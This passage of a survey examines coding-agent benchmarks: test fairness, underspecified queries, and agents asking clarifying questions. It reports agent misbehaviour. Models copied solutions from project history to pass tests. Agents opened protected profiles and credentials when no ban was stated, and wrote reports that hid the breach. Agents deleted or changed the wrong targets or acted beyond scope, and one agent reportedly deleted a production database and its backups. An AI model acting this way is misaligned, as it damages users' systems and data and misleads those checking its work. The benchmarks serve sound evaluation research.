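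*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) keeps the developers' tests and adds information to the query. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public. Each query has a rewritten issue, called the problem statement, and a list of requirements based on the tests. If the solution creates or changes public functions or classes, the query also gives their names, locations, inputs and outputs in a list called the interface.

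One task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, a public catalogue of books. According to the problem statement, the catalogue's import tool should consult Google Books when Amazon has no data for a book. One requirement, that the software must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns several matches, is goal information. Another gives the name and file of a function, `stage_from_google_books`. The interface lists separate functions that fetch the raw data, convert it into a catalogue record and prepare it for import. It also describes a general class for looking up books and a specialised one for Amazon.

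An agent with this list no longer has to decide how to divide the work. Deng and colleagues say the requirements describe behaviour and don't prescribe an implementation, but some of the published requirements also prescribe one. One names an existing script and the function that must replace its Amazon-only logic.

The researchers also ran two models on the public tasks with only the problem statement.

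| Model | Full query (%) | Problem statement only (%) | Score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9 | 8.4 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 8.2 | 14.5 |

Without the extra details, both models solved about two thirds fewer tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute the loss to tests that reject valid solutions with different names or behaviour. This is plausible, but the experiment removed function names, required behaviour, file locations and the division of the work together. An agent could have failed because it chose another name, left out a behaviour that nobody had mentioned, or planned badly. The 17.5-point gap is therefore a poor measure of GPT-5's ability to plan. To separate these causes, researchers could remove only the interface, or have engineers judge the solutions that failed.

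### Audits of SWE-Bench Pro

Adding details did not make the tests fair. OpenAI audited the public tasks too, after the best score on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Some tests were too strict, others were so weak that incomplete solutions passed, and some queries left out requirements or contradicted the tests. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the query specified one space, but the hidden test required two. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

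The score of 80.3% is possible even though about 30% of the tasks are broken, because some broken tasks can still be solved. A weak test, for example, makes a task easier. Some models had also copied the correct solution from the project's recorded history, according to The Decoder.

Pro's queries can also reveal more than the tests require. A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. The requirements often included details of the developers' solution that no test checked, which the post calls "requirements inflation". These details give away part of the method without making the grading fairer.

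Aggarwal and Hu compared the two benchmarks using the same method. For each task, they gave the query and the tests to two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every correct fix by a competent developer who had read only the query would pass. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models' answers were no. On tasks with known answers, this procedure caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

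| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as overspecified | 23% | 35% |
| Flagged as severe, because the tests check how the developer wrote the fix | 8% | 16% |

The severe category, which includes tests that need a name the query never gives, is twice as common in Pro, even though Pro supplies interfaces. This may be partly because the interfaces cover public functions, while developers' tests sometimes call private helper functions. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes a Pro task in which an agent wrote a helper's logic directly into the code that needed it. The solution was correct, but the test failed because it tried to import the helper. The example comes from an audit by Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark. The audit found that Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions.

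Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the overspecified tests in Verified, then regraded 2,186 failed solutions from the 30 best submissions, of which 61% passed. Some of the solutions that passed may still be wrong, because loosening the tests for tasks that neither model had flagged also made 29% of failed solutions pass. If all these solutions were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points.

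### FeatureBench: interfaces for whole features

FeatureBench's queries contain more interface information than those of any other benchmark in this family. At the first of its two levels, they average 4,818 words, about 25 times the length of a SWE-bench issue. For each function that the tests call directly, the query gives the file path, the signature (name, inputs and outputs) and the docstring, a description of what the function does. If the original code has no docstring, a language model writes one. Zhou and colleagues wanted a program to be able to grade every solution, without a person or a model judging whether an unexpected design was acceptable.

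They built tasks by removing a working feature from a project. They traced which code the feature's tests used, deleted the parts that other features did not need, and checked that the rest of the project still worked. The benchmark has 200 tasks at two levels:

- **Level 1.** The agent restores the feature inside the existing project, where the surrounding code shows how the feature should fit in.
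- **Level 2.** The agent gets no project code and has to build the same kind of feature from scratch, using only the description and interface.

The table shows success rates for some of the agents.

| Model and harness | All tasks (%) | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex, Codex | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 11.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, OpenHands | 10.5 | 11.4 | 5.9 |
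| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, OpenHands | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Zhou and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that Level 2 is harder. Their percentages are consistent with 166 tasks at Level 1 and 34 at Level 2, so a Level 2 score of 5.9% means two solved tasks. Three of the seven tested combinations of model and harness did slightly better at Level 2. The comparison is also unpaired, because most Level 1 tasks cannot have a Level 2 version.

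Specifying an interface doesn't make a large task easy. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified but only about 11% of FeatureBench, whose Level 1 reference solutions average 790 lines across 16 files. The model dates from late 2025, and current models would probably score higher.

Zhou and colleagues also tested 30 of the tasks with the interface removed from the query, or with the tests visible to the agent.

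| Model | Usual query | No interface | Tests visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 30 solved | 1 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 6 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

They describe a marked decline when the interface was removed, but one model solved only two fewer tasks and the other one fewer. GPT-5.1-Codex still solved five tasks, so it must have found or guessed the names the tests needed, perhaps from the surrounding code. Showing the agents the tests had a much larger effect. The tests specify the expected results precisely, and an agent can run them to find its mistakes. Uncertainty about the required behaviour and unnoticed errors seem to have held the agents back more than missing names did.

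### How people phrase their requests

Benchmark builders have been making queries longer, but people who use coding agents tend to write short ones. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) analysed 4,782 conversations between developers and the coding agent in JetBrains' programming tools. The first message averaged 31 words, compared with 195 for a SWE-bench issue, and later messages averaged 16 to 19. In about half the conversations, the developer sent only one message.

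An agent can have enough information even when the prompt is short. In a software project described in *Codified Context* (2026), over 80% of 2,801 prompts had 100 words or fewer, but the agent also had written background about the project. The paper suggests that this background reduced the need to explain things in each prompt. This remains a hypothesis, because the paper covers only one project and has no comparison without the background.

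People also don't write every request themselves. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them, early adopters who may not be typical. *RealSWE* (2026) took 1,589 requests to write or debug code from this collection and tried to keep only those that users had written. It removed 871, including 542 written by a language model and 273 inserted by software tools. This makes sense for a study of how people write, but a benchmark of everyday use should arguably include requests from other models, which made up about a third of the 1,589.

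Rewriting a benchmark's formal issues as short requests can make it more realistic. *RealSWE* rephrases its queries in the style of real users and keeps that style constant across the versions of each task. A difference in scores between versions therefore can't come from style, so it is better evidence of how the information in the queries affects performance.

Shorter requests, however, make the problem of unstated details worse if the old hidden tests stay in place. Someone might shorten the Pyreverse issue to "pyreverse ignores my type hints, please fix it". That user would probably accept any clear way of showing the type, but the tests would still require a function called `get_annotation`. A lower score on the short version would overstate how often the agent fails users. A real user could also answer questions, which the later benchmarks Ambig-SWE and LHAW allow the agent to ask.

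### Fair grading without giving away the design

Supplying the interface makes the developers' tests fairer but leaves less of the design to the agent. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) treats solving an original issue and solving a more detailed specification as separate conditions, and recommends reporting where added requirements came from. A score on SWE-Bench Pro's full queries mostly shows whether an agent can carry out a partly specified design, and is weaker evidence that the agent could have produced that design itself.

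Builders can reduce this problem by revealing fewer names. The instructions for interface notes in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) allow only functions and classes that are new or clearly changed and that the tests use directly. For the Pyreverse task, the note would give `get_annotation` and little else, but the agent would still learn that the developers had written a separate function to read type hints.

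Behavioural tests avoid the conflict by checking what the software does from the outside. A behavioural test for Pyreverse would run the tool on the example in the issue and look for the type in the diagram, so the agent could organise its code in any way. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests programs only through their command line, their files or the interfaces that other programs use. In some tasks, it compares the output with that of an existing program, such as the database SQLite. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve's benchmark DeepSWE uses hand-written behavioural tests for 113 tasks. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are also less likely to have memorised them.

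Builders can also repair developers' tests. In one *Longtail-SWE* task, the software had to accept a description in a second text format. The original tests also required it to convert descriptions from the old format, but the query did not mention conversion. Three solutions by Claude Opus 5.5 failed for this reason alone. All three passed after the builders removed the extra requirement, and the tests still checked the behaviour the query described.

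Even with behavioural tests, the task must give complete goal information. The Pyreverse issue suggests `a : String`, but the code uses `str`, and a test that accepts only one of these in the diagram would be as unfair as one that requires `get_annotation`. An agent can also produce the right behaviour in the wrong way. One *Multi-step SWE* task asks the agent to remove the causes of certain warnings. Turning the warnings off would pass a naive check, so the test has to capture them inside the running program.

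Some names are part of a software library's behaviour, because other programmers need them to use its functions and parameters. Django's `edit_only` is one such name, so even a test that checks the feature from the outside has to use it. A fair query would have to include the name, or let the agent choose one and report it to the grader.

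## AM-Bench and UnderSpecBench: leaving out goals, context and constraints

AM-Bench and UnderSpecBench deliberately leave details out of queries, whereas SWE-bench queries omit them by accident. Both benchmarks keep the correct result the same and compare what agents do. Most of the missing details concern the goal, so a lower score is weak evidence about planning and better evidence of how agents behave when they don't know exactly what the user wants. In both benchmarks, agents asked for the missing detail in only a minority of runs.

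### Seven versions of a task

Huang and colleagues (not the Huang and colleagues who built SciSkillBench) released AM-Bench in October 2026. They adapted 28 of its 48 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and the other 20 from the workplace tasks in *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The tasks include transcribing audio, scheduling meetings, setting file permissions and repairing a broken network connection.

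Each task has a full version and six reduced ones. The researchers sorted the information in the full version into the goal (what the agent should deliver), the context (which inputs, sources and tools to use) and the constraints (what the agent may not open or change). Each of the three has an ambiguous version, whose wording has several reasonable readings, and a missing version, which leaves the information out. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the reduced versions and the researchers reviewed them.

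In the full version of the simplest task, the agent has to count the lines in `in/input.txt` and submit the number with a tool called `file_submit_linecount`. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the agent is asked for "a suitable summary" of the file. In the version with no goal, the query names the file and lists what the agent may not open, but contains no request. The correct result is the line count in every version.

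Huang and colleagues illustrate the context and constraint versions with two other tasks.

| Task | Full | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales report (context) | Names the source to trust and the submission tool, and shows the data format to submit | Refers to "available task sources" and names the submission tool, but no longer shows the format | Names no source, submission tool or output file |
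| Meeting schedule (constraints) | Forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets | Forbids only material that is clearly secret, while the tool descriptions present the profile and the packet as part of submitting the work | Contains no such ban, and invites the agent to use validation material that seems useful |

The goal and constraint versions remove goal information, while the context versions remove both goal and method information. In the sales task, the order of the tool calls is method information, but the data format is goal information if the grader inspects it. The full query includes field names such as `exclude_status`. The ambiguous query leaves them out but still requires the "exact json summary", so unless a tool supplies the names, the agent has to guess them, as with the function names in SWE-bench.

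### Completion, compliance and success

Huang and colleagues score each run on completion and compliance, and count it as a success only if it passes both. A run passes on completion if the agent produced the required output or final state and carried out the required steps. To score compliance, the grader checks a log of the agent's actions to confirm that it broke none of the constraints in the full version.

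In the file-permissions task, for example, the agent must use five tools, ending with the one that validates the permissions. One run used the other four but skipped validation, so it was compliant but not complete. Another used all five and produced the right file, but it also opened a private user profile and an audit packet. That run was complete but not compliant, and neither run counts as a success.

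The researchers tested five models in four harnesses, with three runs of every version of every task. This gives 20,160 runs in all, or 2,880 for each row of the table.

| Version | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) | Tokens per run (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 106.9 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 126.7 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 119.5 |
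| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 181.1 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 166.0 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 125.9 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 138.1 |

Agents fail differently depending on what the task leaves out. When the goal is unclear, they mostly leave the work unfinished without breaking any rules. With constraints missing, their completion rate is 77.5%, almost as high as when the constraints are stated, but every completed run breaks at least one constraint.

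When the context is unclear, agents also do more work and achieve less. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine what a run costs. The two context versions use an average of 66,600 more tokens per run than the full version, probably because the agents have to find and compare possible sources. With ambiguous context, the average run uses about 69% more tokens than with full information and takes ten turns instead of seven.

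Huang and colleagues examined the action logs of one combination, GLM-5.3 in Codex, more closely. The agent failed to take the required final action in 72% of runs when the goal was missing, consulted irrelevant sources in 75% when the context was ambiguous, and exposed sensitive data in 95% when constraints were missing. Each of these rates was below 4% when the agent had full information.

### Grading against requirements the agent never received

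AM-Bench grades all seven versions against the full version. An agent that answers the request for "a suitable summary" with a good paragraph about the file fails, even though it has done what the query asked. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark that removes information, filters out versions that have become a different valid task. AM-Bench has no such filter, so part of the fall in its scores reflects guessing.

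The repeated runs support this reading. With full information, an agent that solved a task at least once in three runs usually solved it every time:

| Version | Solved at least once in three runs (%) | Solved in all three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 85.0 | 67.0 |
| Goal ambiguous | 39.7 | 10.8 |
| Goal missing | 23.8 | 3.4 |
| Context ambiguous | 42.9 | 14.2 |
| Context missing | 34.3 | 7.2 |
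| Constraints ambiguous | 43.3 | 23.5 |

When the goal was missing, only one in seven of the tasks that agents solved at least once was solved in all three runs, compared with almost four in five when agents had full information. This is consistent with lucky guesses but doesn't prove them, because agents' results also vary between runs on tasks that are merely hard.

Some hidden requirements concern the steps rather than the result, so an agent can lose credit for reaching a correct result by a different route. In a task about website access logs, GPT-5.6 Sol read the right data and submitted a report that passed the output checks. The run still counts as incomplete because the model did not call the tool that lists the available tools and opened a preview dashboard. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem in the current version of Harness-Bench by grading only the final files and the final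 state of the workspace, and by having reviewers compare the scoring rules with what each query states.

The 0% for missing constraints calls for even more caution. In the meeting task, the full query forbids the agent to open the readiness profile and the validation packet. The reduced query drops the ban but also tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and its description of the packet no longer mentions that it contains credentials. An agent that does so breaks a rule it has never seen. Huang and colleagues' instructions for writing these versions allow such invitations, so the meeting task is probably not the only example. A cleaner test would remove the ban without adding an invitation.

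With full information, the agents finished the tasks without the protected material, so they didn't need it. When the ban was left out, they broke a constraint in more than 95% of runs, which suggests that they open whatever looks relevant rather than only what they need.

A user might never notice that an agent has broken a constraint. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 12 reports for the access-log task, six with full information and six with ambiguous constraints. All 12 are identical, character for character, even though the model had broken a constraint in five of those runs.

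### The time limit and unanswered questions

Each run has a 300-second limit. The limit affects runs with ambiguous context most, because agents spend longer searching. They ran out of time in 9.5% of these runs, compared with 3.9% of runs with full information. But the limit explains little of the overall drop in success. Excluding the runs that timed out, agents succeed in 79.2% of runs with full information and 30.8% of those with ambiguous context, so the difference remains about 48 points.

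A more serious limitation is that nobody answers the agent's questions, so asking one usually ends in an incomplete run. In one run of the file-permissions task with the goal missing, GLM-5.3 listed the tools, read the policy and asked which permissions the user wanted. It changed nothing while it waited. Most users would prefer this to a guess, but it gets the same score as giving up.

Agents asked most often when the query plainly had no task in it:

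| Version | Runs with a question (%) | Observed success (%) | Estimated success if questions had answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 31.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 15.6 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

For the last column, if an agent asked a question during a run, Huang and colleagues gave that run the agent's average result on the full version of the same task. This assumes that the answer would restore everything the query left out, and it ignores any rules the agent broke before asking. Even with these generous assumptions, every reduced version has less than half the success rate of the full one.

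The estimate does reverse one comparison. Agents do worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one in the observed results, but better if their questions are answered. They can see that a query with no task is incomplete, whereas "a suitable summary" looks like a task, so they are more likely to attempt it and produce the wrong thing.

In the closer look at GLM-5.3 in Codex, 112 of 141 runs with the goal missing neither completed the task nor broke a rule. The agent asked a question in 55 of these runs and stopped without asking one in the other 57.

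### Which models fall furthest

The models rank differently when information is left out. The table compares their average success across the four harnesses. The full-information figures combine the published results for each harness.

| Model | Full version (%) | Average of the six reduced versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9 | 24.8 |
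| GLM-5.3 | 68.9 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5 | 19.5 |

The two GPT-5.6 models lead with full information but come fourth and fifth on the reduced versions. With full information, GPT-5.6 Luna led DeepSeek V4 Flash by only three runs, succeeding in 475 of 576 compared with 472. The reversal between GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 is larger, with Sol going from 15 points ahead to almost 7 behind.

The time limit can't explain why the GPT-5.6 models came last, since it mostly affected the other models. On the reduced versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time in 17.5% of its runs and GLM-5.3 in 9.7%, while neither GPT-5.6 model did so in more than 1.2%. Leaving out those runs would put GLM-5.3 first, at about 26%, and still leave the GPT-5.6 models last. The GPT-5.6 models also didn't lose points by asking more questions, since GPT-5.6 Luna asked in 6.8% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 13.2%, compared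 with 15% to 18% for the others.

The NanoBot harness accounts for a large part of the GPT models' low scores on the reduced versions. In NanoBot, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 4.9% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%, while GLM-5.3 reached 30.6%, the best result of all 20 model-harness combinations. Without NanoBot, GPT-5.6 Sol averages 20.4%, close to GLM-5.3 (21.5%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (21.0%), though it has still lost a large lead.

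The GPT-5.6 models also do badly only on the goal and context versions. With ambiguous constraints, where the agent still knows what to produce, GPT-5.6 Sol ties with GLM-5.3 for the largest share of tasks solved at least once (49%). So these models seem worse at guessing an unstated goal or finding the intended source, but no worse at following an ambiguous constraint. Whether that is a fault depends on the user's request. A user who forgot to state their goal may welcome a good guess about a report, but not about which files to delete.

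The ranking of the four harnesses also changes, and NanoBot falls from second with full information to last on the reduced versions. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average on the reduced versions by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

### UnderSpecBench: commands that can do damage

UnderSpecBench separates harmless questions from failed attempts, which AM-Bench groups together, and it does so for work in which a wrong guess can destroy something. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a software project, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. The paper also recounts a 2026 case in which an agent reportedly deleted a company's production database and its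 backups while working on the test system.

Every family has one correct action and one environment. Only the instruction changes, along three axes:

- **Clarity of intent** has four levels, from an explicit command to a vague one with hints that the system is in live use.
- **Certainty of target** also has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
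- **Possible extent of damage** has two levels, a contained system and a shared or production one.

In an invented example, an agent has to delete an abandoned branch called `tmp-login`. A clear instruction would name the branch and tell the agent to delete it. "Delete the old branch" makes the target uncertain if there are several old branches, and "sort out `tmp-login`" makes the intent unclear. On the damage axis, the same request could apply to a private test project or, at a higher level, to a project that the whole company uses.

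The axes combine into 32 instructions per family, or 2,208 in all. The researchers wrote the most explicit instruction in each family by hand and produced the other 31 by substituting phrases. Agents ran in isolated containers and could run commands without asking for approval.

A program compares the state of the system before and after the run. The run is a safe success if the agent performed the intended action and nothing else. It has a wrong target if the agent acted on another object, such as a colleague's branch. It goes beyond the requested scope if the agent did more than necessary, even on the right target, for instance by running a command that also deletes other things. One run can have both faults. If the agent did not act, a language model classifies its final message as a question, a refusal or a deferral, such as a plan it did not carry out. A human annotator agreed with the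 model on 85 of 100 such cases.

### What agents do when the target is unclear

The table shows results for the five combinations of model and harness, as percentages of all runs.

| Model and harness | Acted (%) | Safe success (%) | Wrong target (%) | Beyond scope (%) | Either fault (%) | Asked a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4, OpenCode | 83.0 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
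| Codex-5.1-mini, OpenCode | 57.5 | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 48.4 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenCode | 47.7 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| Codex-5.1-mini, Codex | 48.1 | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 |

All five agents overstepped more often than they safely succeeded. The paper's abstract gives a fault rate of 55.8% to 67.8%, but this covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the rate is 27.0% to 46.3%.

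DeepSeek V4 has the most safe successes and also the most faults. When it acted, it was about as accurate as Claude Haiku 4.5, but it acted far more often. A benchmark that counted only successes would rank it first and hide its faults. This is also a reason to be cautious about AM-Bench's ranking, since an agent that always guesses will sometimes guess right.

The next table shows how the outcome depends on each axis, counting only the runs in which the agent acted.

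| Axis | Safe success, clearest or safest level (%) | Safe success, vaguest or riskiest level (%) | Wrong target, same two levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of target | 67.9 | 8.6 | 9.6 and 75.1 |
| Clarity of intent | 50.9 | 29.4 | 31.9 and 50.4 |
| Possible extent of damage | 42.4 | 43.0 | 37.3 and 37.6 |

An uncertain target does by far the most harm. This partly follows from the setup, because an agent that picks one of several matching objects will usually pick the wrong one. The more informative result is that agents still acted in 59.5% of runs when the target was most uncertain, compared with 70.9% when it was clear. According to Ji and colleagues' reading of the logs, agents chose a plausible object based on what they could see around them, without checking which one the user meant.

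Missing information does not explain every fault. Even when the target was unique, the agent went beyond the requested scope in 31.4% of the runs in which it acted. That figure averages over all levels of the other two axes, so it includes many instructions that were vague about the intended action and is not a baseline for fully explicit commands.

The warning about damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted (65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones). Ji and colleagues conclude that agents react to gaps in an instruction but not to the danger of the command. There may be a milder explanation, because only the wording changes between the two damage levels, and an agent that inspects its surroundings sees the same small environment in both. The vaguer levels of intent also add hints of a live system, which blurs the contrast. Still, all five agents showed the same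 lack of caution.

Whether agents went beyond the requested scope depended more on the kind of system than on the warning. They did so in 14% to 38% of runs on tasks that change a single object, such as a branch or a build file, compared with 60% on tasks involving live traffic or deployments and 77% on shared infrastructure. A change to a routing rule can affect every service that depends on it, so a slightly broad command has wider effects. However, the tasks also differ between systems, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of system from that of the tasks' difficulty.

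### Gaps that agents can see

Agents asked questions more often as the target became less certain, but the rate did not increase steadily as the intent became vaguer. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30% of runs with the clearest intent, 63% at the third level and 50% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent a specific question to ask, while a very vague intent does not. For example, when the target is missing, the agent can list the branches and ask which one the user means.

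In AM-Bench, agents asked for clarification in almost a third of runs when the goal was missing and in about a twentieth when constraints were. An agent can see that a query lacks a goal, but it can't tell from the query whether a ban was left out or never existed. It can only avoid breaking an unstated rule by being careful in general, for example by opening no more than the task requires.

The harness affects how often agents ask. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it tended to stop with a plan instead. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a tool, but they did not test this.

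UnderSpecBench covers only three models, two of them small ones from 2025. It also tests agents that run without supervision, whereas many users have to approve an agent's commands. That approval may protect them less than it seems to. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests.

The tendency to act also appears when the right response is to do nothing. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* tested agents on 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The five models proposed unwanted code changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling agents to reproduce the bug before changing anything helped, but they then sometimes left a bug alone when it was only partly fixed.

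## Ambig-SWE and LHAW: letting the agent ask for missing details

When a query leaves something out, an agent can plan around the gap, search for the detail, guess, or ask the user. AM-Bench only estimated how much performance the user's answers would recover. Ambig-SWE and LHAW let the agent put questions to a second language model, which plays the user and has the missing details. In both benchmarks, the answers recovered part of the lost performance, but many agents seldom asked unless prompted to.

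### Three versions of a GitHub issue

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, a paper first posted as "Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering", used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in three conditions:

- **Full.** The agent gets the original issue and the developers' discussion of it. It cannot ask questions.
- **Hidden.** The agent gets only a short summary of the issue and cannot ask questions.
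- **Interaction.** The agent gets the summary and has to question a simulated user, in at most three exchanges.

GPT-4o wrote the summaries, with instructions to make them too abstract for a coding agent to solve. They are vaguer than most vague issues in real projects, which tend to include some code or an error message. They also leave out information about both the goal and the method, so the drop from Full to Hidden doesn't measure planning alone.

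GPT-4o also simulates the user. It has the full issue, the discussion and a list of the files that need changing, and should reply that it doesn't have the information if a question goes beyond these. The file list is method information that even the agent in the Full condition doesn't get.

Interaction raised the success rate of all six models, by as much as 74% over the Hidden condition. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full performance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. (The figure for Claude Sonnet 4 is less certain, because the paper gives conflicting success rates for it.)

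These are shares of the Full score. Interaction recovers a smaller share of the loss. Suppose an agent solves 50% of tasks with the full issue, 30% with the summary and 40% when it can ask questions. It reaches 80% of its Full score but recovers only half of the loss. One passage in the paper describes the 80% as a share of the loss, which overstates the benefit.

### Noticing that something is missing

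In the Interaction condition, the prompt tells the agent that the user has details it wasn't given, so the agent doesn't have to notice the gap. Without such a prompt, the models almost never asked. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either the full issue or the summary and recorded whether they asked anything in their first three turns. They tried three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. The table shows each model's results with the prompt that worked best for it.

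| Model | Correct decisions (%) | Asked about a full issue (%) | Didn't ask about a summary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89 | 3 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 24 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 | 30 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63 | 6 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52 | 93 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Random guessing would give 50%. Llama asked about nearly every issue and Qwen 3 Coder asked about none, so neither distinguished the two kinds. With a neutral prompt, even Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries.

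The test has two weaknesses. It counts an agent as failing to ask if the agent explores the code for several turns first. It also penalizes any question about a full issue, although OpenAI's audit found Verified tasks whose tests require things the issue doesn't mention. For example, an agent would lose credit for sensibly asking how Pyreverse should display a type.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods still often miss necessary questions when they leave the decision to the model. Its own method generates many possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. This method chose questions better than three others with all four agents tested, including one built on GPT-5.5.

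### Useful questions and wasted ones

Vijayvargiya and colleagues divide the answers into those that describe the expected behaviour or the error and those that give the location of the files to change. The agent could find the locations itself by searching the code.

Locations still seem to have helped most models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obtained them for 9% of the issues and solved 60% of those, compared with 38% of the rest. DeepSeek-V2 obtained them for 31% and solved 13% of those, compared with 5% of the rest. The agents chose when to ask, so the two groups contain different issues and the comparison is only suggestive. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it had the locations, and it often searched the code again anyway, as though following a fixed routine.

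The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code before asking about what they couldn't find there. In one task, the summary described a method failing on a certain kind of input but didn't name the method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked which method it was, and the simulated user named `Header.fromstring`. In another task, Llama asked about known workarounds, but the user couldn't answer. DeepSeek asked how a class currently worked, which it could have learned from the code.

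Qwen 3 Coder averaged six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged four, but the answers added almost the same amount of information by the researchers' measure. Claude Sonnet 4 also took more steps with interaction, averaging 75 compared with 65 without it.

### How LHAW removes information

Ambig-SWE blurs a whole issue at once. LHAW, by Pu and colleagues, removes one or two specific details, so it can show which kinds of detail matter. Its 285 reduced queries come from SWE-Bench Pro, from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of online tools, and from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company. The researchers chose tasks on which agents already did reasonably well, so that a later failure would more likely come from the missing detail. They then followed four steps:

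1. **Find the details.** A language model marks each piece of information in the query and classes it as goal (what to produce), constraint (rules, thresholds or methods), input (where the data are) or context.
2. **Score them.** The model rates how much harm a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one, each as 0, 0.5 or 1. The priority for removal is harm × (1 − guessability). The name of an output file might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because only the user can supply it. An input file's name might score 0.5, because the agent can list the folder.
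3. **Remove them.** The model deletes the detail, or replaces it with a vague or generic phrase. The released benchmark uses deletion.
4. **Run agents.** Several attempts at each reduced query show what the removal does to the outcome.

In one task, the agent has to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue (`#87CEEB`) and centre the contents of every cell. The reduced query still includes the instruction to change the header colour but doesn't specify the colour.

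The last step is to sort the queries by what happened in the runs. The project's code page lists the response that counts as correct for each class.

| Class | What happened in the runs | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | All failed, with differing results | Ask |
| Divergent | Some succeeded | Proceed |
| Benign | All succeeded | Proceed |
| New task | All reached the same result, which fits the reduced query but not the original | None, because the query is discarded |

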